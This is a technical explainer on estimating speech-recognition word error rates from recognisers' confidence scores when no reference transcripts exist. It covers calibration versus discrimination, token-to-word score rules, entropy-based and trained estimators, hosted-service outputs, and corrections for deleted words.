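# Using model confidence to estimate speech recognition errors when there are no reference transcripts

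## Word error rate and confidence scores

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) programs, or recognisers, convert speech into text. Their accuracy is usually measured by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the output divided by the number of words the speaker said. Counting these errors requires a reference transcript, a human transcript that evaluators treat as correct. Most recorded speech has no reference transcript, but many recognisers give each output word a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the word is correct. Evaluators sometimes use these scores to estimate errors when they have no reference transcript.

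A company might have 2,000 hours of recorded customer calls and no transcripts. It needs to choose between two recognisers, or wants to know whether callers with one accent get worse transcripts than callers with another. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) reports that professionally transcribing an hour of English audio takes three to six hours and costs $90 to $180 in the United States. At that price, transcribing the whole archive would cost $180,000 to $360,000. For research interviews, *Halving transcription time* (2025) reports five to ten hours of typing per hour of talk.

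Published test results are a poor substitute, because which of two recognisers makes fewer errors can depend on the audio. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recognisers on 129 hours of role-played service calls in fourteen English accents. OpenAI's Whisper had an average error rate of 16.0% for version 2 and 15.0% for version 3, but version 2 made fewer errors on seven of the accents and version 3 on six. Version 3 had the lower average only because of Indian English, where its error rate was 11.9% and version 2's was 33.0%. Speaking style can matter as much as accent. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) measured error rates of 7.4% for Zoom's recogniser and 7.3% for one of OpenAI's on quiet dictation by a single speaker. When the same speaker whispered, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%. The company therefore needs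 evidence from its own calls.

### Counting word errors

Suppose a caller says "please send the new card to my work address today", and the recogniser's output, known as the hypothesis, reads "please send a new card to my old work address". To count the errors, a scoring program lines up the two texts word by word:

| Reference | please | send | the | new | card | to | my | – | work | address | today |
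|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | please | send | a | new | card | to | my | old | work | address | – |
| Error | | | substitution | | | | | insertion | | | deletion |

With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%.

Pairing the two texts strictly by position, first word with first word and so on, would give four errors, because every word after "my" would be misaligned. The scoring program instead chooses the alignment with the lowest total penalty. In sclite, the scoring program of the US standards agency NIST, the penalty is 0 for a correct pair, 3 for an insertion or a deletion, and 4 for a substitution, so one substitution has a lower penalty than a deletion next to an insertion.

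The counts of each error type are less reliable than the total. If a recogniser turns "new card" into "car", either "new" was dropped and "card" was misheard, or "new" was misheard and "card" was dropped. The total is two errors either way, but von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, warn that no program can classify error types reliably. WER can exceed 100%, because extra words add errors without adding to N.

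WER also depends on the reference transcript and the rules for comparing texts. Mansoor and colleagues counted "seven" in place of "7" as an error, but many evaluators convert numbers to one form first. When Beck and colleagues added conversions of this kind suited to their own data, WER fell by about one percentage point for every recogniser. Human transcribers also make mistakes. Beck and colleagues sent a tenth of their segments back for review because a recogniser confidently disagreed with the transcript, and about 40% of those contained minor faults. A difference of half a percentage point between two recognisers means little unless both were scored with the same rules and references.

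To calculate the word error rate (WER) for a collection of calls, the evaluator divides the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. Averaging the rates of separate utterances gives a different and often misleading answer. Suppose one caller says only "yes" and the recogniser writes "guess", while another speaks 50 words and the recogniser gets two wrong. The two rates are 100% and 4%, which average 52%. Pooling the counts gives 3 errors in 51 words, or 5.9%. Pylkkönen, Drugman and Bisani give pooling as the rule for WER in *Optimizing Speech Recognition Evaluation Using Stratified Sampling*, and *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) follows it.

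The choice matters because short turns are common in conversation. In *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026), the median word error rate was exactly 100% at every segment length from one word to seven, and 84% for segments of ten words or more. Part of that difference is arithmetic, since a one-word segment can score only 0%, 100%, 200% and so on, and one wrong word plus one extra word gives 200%. Pooling, however, gives more weight to callers who talk more.

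### What a confidence score means

NIST's scoring manual defines a word's confidence score as the system's best estimate of the probability that the word is correct, where "correct" depends on the alignment with the reference. In the example, "a" and "old" are incorrect in the hypothesis and the other eight words are correct. Recognisers compute their scores in different ways, and some also report a single score for an utterance or a transcript. Here, "confidence" on its own means the score of a word.

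Even perfect confidence scores would not give WER directly, because a deleted word is not in the hypothesis and so has no score. Gillick, Ito and Young point out in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* that the share of output words that are correct is not one minus WER. In the example, 8 of the 10 output words are correct, which suggests 20% errors, but WER is 30% because "today" was deleted. Most of the errors that Mansoor and colleagues found in Zoom's transcripts of whispered speech were deletions.

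### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two quite separate ways. It has good calibration if its values agree with the observed share correct, so that of all words scored 0.8, 80% are right. It has good discrimination if correct words score higher than wrong ones, whatever the values are. Here are two invented sets of scores for the same ten-word hypothesis:

| Word | Correct? | Inflated scores | Flat scores |
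|---|---|---|---|
| please | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| send | yes | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| a | no | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| new | yes | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| card | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| to | yes | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| my | yes | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| old | no | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| work | yes | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| address | yes | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| **Mean** | **0.80** | **0.968** | **0.80** |

The inflated scores separate correct words from wrong ones perfectly, since the two wrong words have the lowest scores. But the scores are badly calibrated as probabilities. Their mean is 0.968 when only 0.80 of the words are correct, and even the wrong words score above 0.9. The signed calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus the share of output words that are correct, is +0.168, and a positive gap means overconfidence. Modern recognisers are typically overconfident, according to *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation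 in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026).

The flat scores have a gap of zero, and they are also calibrated in the strict sense, because 80% of the words scored 0.80 are right. But they don't show which words are more likely to be wrong. NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* uses this case to explain normalized cross-entropy, its measure of confidence quality. A system that gave every word a confidence equal to the overall fraction of correct words would score exactly zero, meaning that its confidence scores carry no information about individual words. The tutorial adds that a system cannot know that fraction in advance.

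A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 1.0 for the inflated scores and 0.5, no better than chance, for the flat ones. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, describe calibration and discrimination as fully independent properties, and note that AUC stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. For instance, squaring every inflated score would change the implied error rate but leave AUC at 1.0. A high AUC in a product's documentation is therefore no evidence that the average score can be used to estimate the error rate accurately.

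A zero gap between mean confidence and accuracy is also a weaker property than calibration. Suppose half the words score 0.9 and half score 0.7, and 80% of the words in each group are right. The mean confidence of 0.8 matches the accuracy only because the overestimate in the first group cancels the underestimate in the second. On a batch of calls with a larger share of words scoring 0.9, the mean would rise while accuracy stayed at 80%.

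### Three uses of the average

Flagging doubtful words for a person to check mainly needs discrimination. The user can choose whatever threshold works, so inflated scores do no harm; a threshold of 0.95 would catch both errors in the table. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and picked the best threshold for each transcript. The average threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 across recognisers. Even with this tuning, roughly half the flagged words were correct and roughly half the errors went unflagged. The company with the untranscribed calls needs the scores for a different purpose and has no transcripts to tune with.

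Users may want an absolute error rate, such as "about 5% of the words in these transcripts are wrong". *Understanding word confidence scores*, documentation from Deepgram, a company that sells speech recognition, estimates the number of errors as one minus the mean confidence, times the number of words. It also suggests mean confidence as a proxy for transcript quality. The estimate is accurate only if mean confidence matches the share of words that are correct on the audio being transcribed. Because error rates are small, even a small mismatch can produce a large relative error. If 95% of the output words are correct and mean confidence is 0.97, the estimated error rate is 3% instead of 5%, which is too low by two fifths. Deepgram cautions that high average confidence does not guarantee a low WER on any particular transcript.

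Choosing between two recognisers looks easier, since only the order matters. Write C for a recogniser's mean confidence, A for its share of correct output words and G for its signed calibration gap. By definition C = A + G, so for two recognisers

C₁ − C₂ = (A₁ − A₂) + (G₁ − G₂).

Comparing two recognisers by their mean confidence can work even if both are overconfident, provided that they are overconfident to about the same degree. There is no general reason to expect this, because their developers may define and adjust the scores differently, and Deepgram advises customers not to compare raw scores across providers. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, SpeechText.AI had a mean confidence of 0.98 and a WER of 13%, while AssemblyAI had a mean confidence of 0.92 and a WER of 6%. Choosing the recogniser with the higher confidence would have meant choosing the one with about twice the error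 rate. Flagging low-confidence words avoids this problem because it compares words only within one recogniser's output.

Mean confidence has predicted accuracy better within a single system. Gillick and colleagues fitted a confidence model on transcribed speech from each of four collections. Across test speakers, mean confidence correlated with the share of words correct at between 0.82 and 0.89 in every collection. They left open how to compare confidence scores across recognisers or collections.

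Measuring the gap in error rate between groups of speakers involves only one recogniser, but the size of the gap matters as well as its direction. The equation above still applies, with the two groups in place of the two recognisers, so any difference in overconfidence between the groups directly adds error to the estimated gap. The evaluator needs scores that are calibrated within each group. For example, among words scored 0.8, 80% must be correct for each accent.

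Good calibration on the whole collection or on one of the groups does not ensure this. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove a general result about scores for yes-or-no outcomes that applies directly. Suppose the two groups have the same spread of scores among correct words and the same spread among wrong words, but different proportions of wrong words. If any score value occurs on both correct and wrong words, scores calibrated for one group are miscalibrated for the other. For example, one group may have 80 correct and 20 wrong words at a score of 0.8. If the other group has twice as many wrong words per correct word, it has 40 wrong words for every 80 correct ones at that score, so only 67% are right.

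Mean confidence can understate the difference in accuracy between two accents. Suppose a recogniser gets 90% of its output words right for one accent and 80% for the other, and in both groups correct words average 0.95 and wrong words 0.65. Mean confidence is then 0.92 for the first accent and 0.89 for the second, a gap of three points where accuracy differs by ten. The full ten points would appear if scores for words in the harder accent were also low enough. Those scores may instead be too high, since Deepgram's documentation warns that a model can be "confidently wrong" on heavy accents that its training data represent poorly. If wrong words in the second group average 0.80 instead of 0.65, mean confidence is 0.92 for both accents, although a threshold could still pick out many of the doubtful words in either group.

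## Obtaining a confidence score from a recogniser

A company that runs a recogniser on its own computers can calculate confidence scores from the probabilities the recogniser produces while transcribing. A customer of a hosted service can use only what the service returns, which sometimes does not include a score. An evaluator who has some transcribed speech can also train a separate program to score the words. Scores computed in different ways from the same output can have very different averages, so the choice of method affects the error estimate.

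### Token probabilities

Most current recognisers write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step the recogniser gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score s(v), and a function called softmax turns these raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σᵤ exp(s(u)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The simplest confidence score is the probability of the token that ends up in the transcript. It takes almost no extra computing and no reference transcripts, but the evaluator needs access to the recogniser's output probabilities.

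These probabilities are often too high. NVIDIA's *Entropy-Based Methods for Word-Level ASR Confidence Estimation* traces the problem to training, which rewards a recogniser most for giving the right token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The recogniser learns to put nearly all the probability on one token, so a wrong token often gets a probability above 0.9.

Some correct tokens score too low. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and finally outputs the one with the best total score. That transcript may include a token that was only the second most probable at its step. Jia and Van hamme point out that such a token cannot have a probability above 0.5 even if it is right, so their estimator uses the ranks of tokens as well as their scores.

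In many recognisers, the probability of a token depends on the text so far as well as on the sound, so a word can score high with little support from the audio. Suppose a caller says "thank you very" and noise covers the next word. From the text alone, the recogniser might give "much" a probability of 0.98 and "kindly" 0.02. If the noise fits both words equally well, the probability of "much" stays at 0.98. If the sound fits "kindly" five times better, the odds of "much" against "kindly" become 0.98 to 0.10, and "much" still scores 0.91. Recognisers don't do this calculation in separate steps, but a good probability estimate would behave the same way.

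The high score is usually justified, since callers nearly always say "much" there. It becomes misleading when callers use wording that was rare in the training data, such as unusual names or dialect grammar. A mistake can also raise the scores of the tokens that follow it. If a recogniser mishears "Los Altos" as "Los Angeles", the last tokens of "Angeles" may score close to 1, because hardly anything else follows "Los Ang". Jia and Van hamme list bias from language models, which predict text from text, among the reasons softmax probabilities are unreliable as confidence scores.

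### From tokens to words

WER counts words, so the evaluator has to combine the token scores of each word. Suppose a recogniser writes "refunded" as "re", "fund" and "ed", with probabilities 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99. Four common rules give four different word scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | smallest of 0.95, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.99 | 0.56 |
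| Mean | (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.99) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Last token | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If every word in a transcript had these token scores, one minus the mean confidence would be 44% using the product of the scores and 1% using only the last token's score.

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole token sequence, given the audio and the earlier text. It falls as words get longer. At 0.95 per token, a one-token word scores 0.95 and a three-token word scores 0.86. Jia and Van hamme use the mean, which removes this effect of length, and interpret it as the expected proportion of correct tokens. That is usually higher than the probability that the word is correct, because one wrong token makes the whole word wrong.

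Confidence scores work better when they penalise long words, as the product and the minimum of a word's token scores tend to do. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) compared both with the mean on four test sets, with error rates from 2.7% to 28.6%. Both separated correct words from wrong ones significantly better than the mean did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On the hardest set, AUC was 0.65 for the product, 0.63 for the minimum and 0.61 for the mean. Penalising long words probably helps because words with more tokens are wrong more often. *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (Laptev and Ginsburg, 2022) reports that one recogniser got 1.1% of words with one or two tokens wrong, and 5.5% of words with more than six.

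*Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) got the best results for OpenAI's Whisper by using the lowest token probability in a word as the word's confidence score. The last token's raw probability is a poor choice, since "ed" is easy to predict after "refund" whether or not the caller said "refunded". Using the last token's score works well only for estimators trained to give the whole word's score at that token.

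These results concern discrimination; Oneață and colleagues did not test calibration.

### Scores from the whole distribution

The probability of the chosen token ignores how the recogniser spread the rest. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two steps at which the top token has a probability of 0.6. At one step the remaining 0.4 all goes to a single rival, and at the other it is split equally among three. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, distinguishes the two cases:

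H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v).

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln V, when all V tokens are equally likely. A simple confidence score is therefore F = 1 − H(p) / ln V. It gives 0.51 for the step with one rival and 0.20 for the step with three. Neither score is the probability that the token is correct, which the recogniser estimated as 0.6 at both steps. Computing the score requires the probabilities of all V tokens at every step, so the evaluator usually has to run the recogniser locally.

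Laptev and Ginsburg, both at NVIDIA, made the score more sensitive to small probabilities. They replaced H with Tsallis entropy,

Hα(p) = (Σᵥ p(v)^α − 1) / (1 − α), with α = 1/3,

and rescaled it exponentially:

F = (exp(−Hα) − exp(−max Hα)) / (1 − exp(−max Hα)).

An exponent of 1/3 turns a probability of 0.001 into 0.1, so even unlikely tokens affect the confidence score noticeably. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each, Hα is about 1.5 and, with a vocabulary of a thousand tokens, the confidence score is only 0.22. Laptev and Ginsburg recommend using the lowest score among a word's tokens as the word's score.

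They compared the entropy score with the product of maximum probabilities on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, using two recognisers. The first was a CTC model, which computes a distribution for each short slice of audio. On a 0-to-100 measure of how well low scores pick out wrong words, the entropy score raised the result from 14.6 to 30.8 on the clearer recordings and from 32.4 to 47.0 on the harder ones. AUC improved less, from 0.82 to 0.85 and from 0.85 to 0.88 respectively. The second recogniser was a transducer, which also takes earlier tokens into account. They report that the entropy score detected its wrong words up to four times as well as maximum probability did.

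The scores were much less successful as probabilities. Laptev and Ginsburg calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of words with similar scores. For the transducer on the harder recordings, ECE was 29% for the recommended score and 2.9% for the same entropy with the simpler linear scaling. AUC was 0.86 with either scaling, because both put the words in the same order. The linear scores would have a low ECE even if they were uninformative, because they fall in a narrow range near 1 and the recogniser's WER was only 5.1%. Normalized cross-entropy was negative for both versions, so as probabilities they were worse than giving every word the overall share of correct words.

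Entropy without such adjustments can be worse than the plain probability. Oneață and colleagues found that the log probability of the top token separated correct from wrong words better than ordinary entropy on three of their four test sets, and about equally well on the fourth. Entropy did better only after they used transcribed data to fit a temperature, a constant that makes the distribution flatter or sharper.

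Laptev and Ginsburg also fed their recognisers pure noise, for which the correct output is no text. The recognisers produced about 0.4 words per second. With a threshold that rejected 5% of correct words in ordinary speech, the recommended score removed 38% of the words the CTC model produced from noise and 39% of those the transducer produced. For the CTC model, maximum probability removed almost as many, 37%.

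Both recognisers can also output a "blank", which means that no new token belongs at that point. Laptev and Ginsburg left blanks out of the word scores. NVIDIA explains that blanks contain information about speech the recogniser failed to transcribe, which would distort the scores of the words it did transcribe. Leaving blanks out improves the word scores but discards evidence about deletions.

### Word posteriors in older recognisers

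Before recognisers became single neural networks, many stored alternative transcripts in a lattice, a network of possible words with their times and scores. Each path through the lattice is one candidate transcript. Its probability depends on how well it fits the sound and how likely its wording is, relative to all the other paths. A word's posterior probability is the total probability of the paths that contain it.

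Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, give an example in which the speaker said "I'm doing fine". Six of the ten best candidates began with "by", and their probabilities added up to 0.45. The probabilities of the candidates containing "doing" added up to 0.49, and those of the candidates containing "fine" to 0.28. If these probabilities are right, the expected number of correct words in "by doing fine" is 0.45 + 0.49 + 0.28 = 1.22 out of three. It actually contained two. The most probable complete sentence, "I do inside", had an expected 0.79 correct words and actually contained none.

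Mangu and colleagues' method turns the lattice into a confusion network, a row of slots that each hold competing words. If some paths have no word at a slot, the slot also holds a "no word" option with its own probability. Unlike the scores of output words, a confusion network can therefore show that a word may be missing from the transcript.

Mangu and colleagues warn that these posteriors tend to overestimate accuracy, because the lattice contains only some of the possible transcripts and the rest get no probability. In their tests on telephone conversations, slots with only one candidate were correct 97% of the time, even though there was no other candidate to lower the score. Researchers corrected the posteriors with regression, decision trees and neural networks. *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation* (2018) extended the neural approach to every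 word in a lattice, including those left out of the final transcript. Current recognisers can also produce lattices, but Laptev and Ginsburg note that this takes considerable computing power.

### Separately trained estimators

A confidence estimation module is a small neural network trained on transcribed speech to predict which recognised words are correct. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for a Google recogniser. For each token, the module takes the token's identity and position, the recogniser's internal state, the token's log probability and the four highest log probabilities at that step. It also uses the encoded audio, and one version compares up to eight alternative transcripts.

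To create training labels, Qiu and colleagues aligned the recogniser's output with reference transcripts. They labelled correct words 1 and substituted or inserted words 0. Deleted words got no label, so this module does not predict them. Labelling each token separately can mark correct words as wrong, because a word can be split into tokens in more than one way. If the recogniser outputs "morning" as "mor" and "ning" but the reference has "morn" and "ing", both tokens count as wrong although the word is right. Qiu and colleagues therefore labelled whole words and trained the module to score each word at its last token, after it has processed the others.

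On about 14,000 voice searches, AUC was 0.87 for the recogniser's own probabilities, 0.93 for the basic module and 0.94 for the version with eight alternatives. Estimates of each search's accuracy improved less. Qiu and colleagues compared the mean confidence of each search with its share of correct words, and the typical (root mean square) difference fell only from 0.140 to 0.127. Part of the remaining difference is unavoidable because a three-word search, for example, can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% correct.

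An evaluator can rarely build such a module for somebody else's recogniser, because the module needs access to the recogniser's internal state. Aggarwal and colleagues avoided this requirement by adapting a copy of Whisper to take an existing transcript as input along with the audio. They replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. They then trained the decoder on about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, with words labelled as correct or wrong.

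The comparison below covers the Common Voice test set and eight sets from other sources. Whisper-large produced all the transcripts. The first AUC column uses the minimum of Whisper-large's token probabilities. The module has the same design as Qiu and colleagues' module.

| Test set | WER | AUC, token probability | AUC, module | AUC, adapted Whisper-tiny | AUC, adapted Whisper-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
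| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.6% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LibriSpeech, other | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| CHiME-6 | 25.5% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Fleurs | 6.3% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
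| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The adapted Whisper-large was best on every set. The tiny version has fewer than half as many parameters as the module, but beat it on all but the Italian recordings. The module beat the plain token probability on Common Voice, but its AUC was lower on five of the eight other sets, though on the French set the difference was only in the third decimal place. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the module had learned patterns peculiar to Common Voice, while Whisper's original training on 680,000 hours of varied audio protected the adapted versions from this.

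Because the adapted model needs only audio and text, it can also score transcripts from a recogniser that doesn't provide confidence scores. Aggarwal and colleagues tested it on transcripts from an unnamed company's service. AUC was 0.86 for the service's own scores, 0.82 for the adapted Whisper-tiny and 0.94 for the adapted Whisper-large. Using Whisper-large this way means running a second large model over all the audio. It is also unclear whether the average of these scores would match accuracy, because AUC does not measure this and Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted the scores to match observed accuracy before calculating normalized cross-entropy.

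Labels of 1 and 0 treat a nearly correct word like a completely wrong one. Nagarathna, Thishyan Raj and colleagues, in *ASR Confidence Estimation using True Class Lexical Similarity Score*, propose a graded training target known as TruCLeS:

target = (mean probability of the correct tokens) × (similarity in spelling to the correct word).

The first factor uses the probabilities that the recogniser assigns to the correct tokens. Inserted words get a target of 0. Suppose the recogniser outputs "card" instead of "cards" and assigns the correct tokens an average probability of 0.5. The spellings differ by one letter in five, so the similarity is 0.8 and the target is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A correct word has a similarity of 1, but its target is below 1 unless the recogniser is certain of every token. The target is therefore not the probability that a word is correct. The target for "card" is also above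 0, although WER counts the word as a full error.

In tests on Hindi speech with a CTC recogniser, expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.1% with TruCLeS, compared with 19% for a similar module trained on 1s and 0s and 27% for the recogniser's own probabilities. On Hindi recordings from another source, ECE with TruCLeS rose to 4.8%, still far below the others. Results for an English transducer were mixed. On LibriSpeech, TruCLeS reduced ECE from 9.6% with the older labels to 1.2%, but it also reduced normalized cross-entropy, where higher is better, from 0.69 to 0.26. The average score was closer to the truth, but the scores contained less information about which words were wrong.

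### Scores from hosted services

Among hosted services, Deepgram returns a confidence score for each word, while some of OpenAI's recognisers, including gpt-4o-transcribe, return log probabilities for tokens. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create transcription*, describes these as a way "to understand the model's confidence in the transcription". A log probability of −0.51 corresponds to a probability of 0.60. To get a score for each word, the customer has to combine the scores of its tokens. These are the same kind of token probabilities that a locally run recogniser produces, so there is no reason to assume that they are calibrated.

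The hosted version of Whisper returns less detail. According to OpenAI's *Transcriptions* reference page, it gives an average log probability for each segment, but only the text and the start and end times for each word. OpenAI advises treating the log probabilities as failed if the average is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37. The segment average can't replace mean word confidence, because it averages over tokens instead of multiplying the token probabilities within each word. For "refunded" in the example above, the average log probability is −0.19, or 0.83 as a probability, while the product for the whole word is 0.56.

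OpenAI's *Transcription* guide says the company plans to shut down all of these models on February 26, 2027, and recommends gpt-transcribe for recorded audio. The reference page lists log probabilities only for gpt-4o-transcribe and its smaller version. For gpt-transcribe, it lists the text and detected languages but no confidence score. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) lists subtitles, timestamps, translation and speaker labels as features without a direct replacement, but does not mention log probabilities. To estimate errors in gpt-transcribe's transcripts, a company will need a separate estimator, such as an adapted Whisper, or a sample of human transcripts.

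### What to record

Small choices in computing a confidence score can change the result considerably. In *Confidence-based Ensembles of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models*, Gitman, Lavrukhin and colleagues (2023) used confidence to decide which of several recognisers should handle a recording. They searched 2,960 combinations of confidence formula, aggregation rule and temperature, and the best combination generally differed between datasets. For CTC recognisers on British and Irish accents, they picked the intended recogniser on average 58% of the time using the product of token probabilities, 77% using an entropy score with default settings, and 90% using the best combination for each accent.

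An evaluator should record the exact model and version with each set of scores. This may be impossible for a hosted model. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* lists no dated version that a customer could lock in, so the evaluator has to record the date of each request instead. The evaluator should also record the decoding settings, including the beam width, the temperature and any prompt or keywords supplied with the audio. The temperature can vary within one recording, and the hosted version of Whisper reports it for each segment.

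The record should also state the formula for token scores, the rule for combining them into word scores, and how blanks and punctuation were treated. If the software changed "seven" to "7" after scoring, the evaluator needs to note which score the new word received. It is best to save the token scores themselves, so that the evaluator can apply a different combining rule later without transcribing the audio again.

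## Turning confidence scores into an estimated error rate

An evaluator can estimate the number of wrong words in a recogniser's output by subtracting each word's confidence score from one and adding up the results. If the recogniser outputs "my new card" with scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, the expected number of wrong words is 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.41. Dividing the sum for a whole collection by its number of output words gives the confidence-implied error rate, which estimates the share of output words that are wrong and equals one minus the mean confidence. WER is usually higher because it also counts words that the recogniser left out.

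### The expected number of wrong words

Write c₁, c₂, …, c_M for the scores of M output words. If the scores are calibrated, a word with score c is wrong with probability 1 − c, so it adds 1 − c to the expected number of errors:

expected S + I = (1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − c_M).

The sum covers substitutions (S) and insertions (I), the two kinds of error that appear in the output.

The formula holds even if errors tend to occur together. Suppose two neighbouring words each score 0.9. If their errors are independent, there is an 18% chance of one error and a 1% chance of two, which makes 0.2 errors on average. If the words are always both right or both wrong, there is a 10% chance of two errors, which is again 0.2 on average.

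When errors cluster, the actual count is less predictable. For 1,000 words scored 0.95, the expected number of errors is 50. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, a typical distance from that number, is about 7. If they came in runs of ten words, all right or all wrong, it would be about 22. The estimate for a single short call can therefore be far off even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

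To estimate an error rate, the evaluator should add up the words' error probabilities (one minus each score) rather than multiply the scores. The sum is the expected number of wrong words, whether or not errors are independent. For ten words scored 0.95, it is 0.5. The product of the scores, 0.60, is the probability that the whole utterance is correct only if errors are independent. Otherwise, that probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how the errors cluster.

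Outside speech recognition, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses the same average to estimate how often the verdicts of AI safety classifiers are correct, and shows that the estimate is unbiased as long as the scores are calibrated on the current data. The paper assumes that the scores stay calibrated between refittings.

Raw scores are seldom calibrated, so evaluators often adjust them until their average matches the accuracy on labelled data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing estimates of this kind work poorly on medical images when some classes are rare, and fits a separate adjustment for each class. Word scores could have a similar problem, because common words such as "the" would dominate a single adjustment for all words, which might then be wrong for product names. The estimated error rate would then be less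 accurate on calls in which customers mention many products.

### Words missing from the output

The M output words consist of the correct words, the substitutions and the insertions. The reference transcript has no insertions but includes the deleted words (D), so it has N = M − I + D words. In terms of the output,

WER = (S + I + D) / (M − I + D).

Suppose a recogniser outputs 1,000 words with perfectly calibrated scores and a mean confidence of 0.93, and makes 55 substitutions, 15 insertions and 30 deletions. The confidence-implied error rate is 7.0%, which is the share of output words that are wrong (70 of 1,000). The WER is 9.9% (100 errors over 1,015 reference words).

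When mean confidence equals the share of output words that are correct, the confidence-implied error rate can be too low as an estimate of WER but never too high. With K correct words in the output, the shortfall is

WER − (S + I) / M = (D × K + I × (S + I)) / (M × N),

which cannot be negative. In the example it is 2.9 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the deletions. Insertions matter a little, because they make the output longer than the reference. Overconfidence lowers the estimate further.

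Deletions can also make a worse recogniser look better. Suppose a caller says 1,000 words, 60 of them unclear, and two recognisers get all the clear words right. One guesses at the unclear words and gets 20 right and 40 wrong, so its WER is 4%, and calibrated scores would give the same estimate. The other leaves out all 60, so its WER is 6%, but calibrated scores would give an estimate of zero because every word it outputs is correct.

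Deletions can be a noticeable share of all errors. When Kuhn and colleagues aligned the output of nine recognisers with the reference transcripts, they found 7,489 deletions among 394,348 pairs of words, or about two per 100 pairs. The recognisers' word error rates averaged 11%. They excluded deletions from their evaluation of confidence scores, as did Jia and Van hamme.

A crude remedy is to use the deletion and insertion rates from calls that already have transcripts. If those calls had 3 deletions and 1.5 insertions per 100 output words, the estimate in the example would rise from 7.0% to the correct 9.9%. The estimate would be too low again if the new calls were noisier and the recogniser skipped more words.

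### Predicting deletions

A better remedy is to estimate deletions from the audio. *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence ...* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2021) added this to the Google confidence module described earlier. For each output word, the new module estimates the probabilities that it is correct, a substitution or an insertion. It also estimates how many words are missing before the first word, between adjacent words and after the last word.

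Several words may be missing from one gap, so the module treats the number as a Poisson variable, a standard model for counts. With a mean of λ, the probability of k missing words is λᵏe^(−λ) / k!. A gap with λ = 0.1, for example, has a 90% chance of no missing word and a 9% chance of one. Some earlier work had only predicted whether a gap contained any deletion at all. Adding up the means of all the gaps gives an expected number of deletions, D̂. With Ŝ and Î for the expected substitutions and insertions, the estimated error rate is

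(Ŝ + Î + D̂) / (M − Î + D̂).

Suppose a caller says "send the new card today" and the recogniser outputs "send new card today". The module gives each of the four words a probability of 0.95 of being correct, 0.04 of being a substitution and 0.01 of being an insertion. It estimates 0.6 missing words between "send" and "new", and 0.02 in each of the other four gaps. Summing these gives Ŝ = 0.16, Î = 0.04 and D̂ = 0.68, so the estimated WER is 0.88 / 4.64, or 19%. The true WER is 20%, while using the word scores alone would give 5%.

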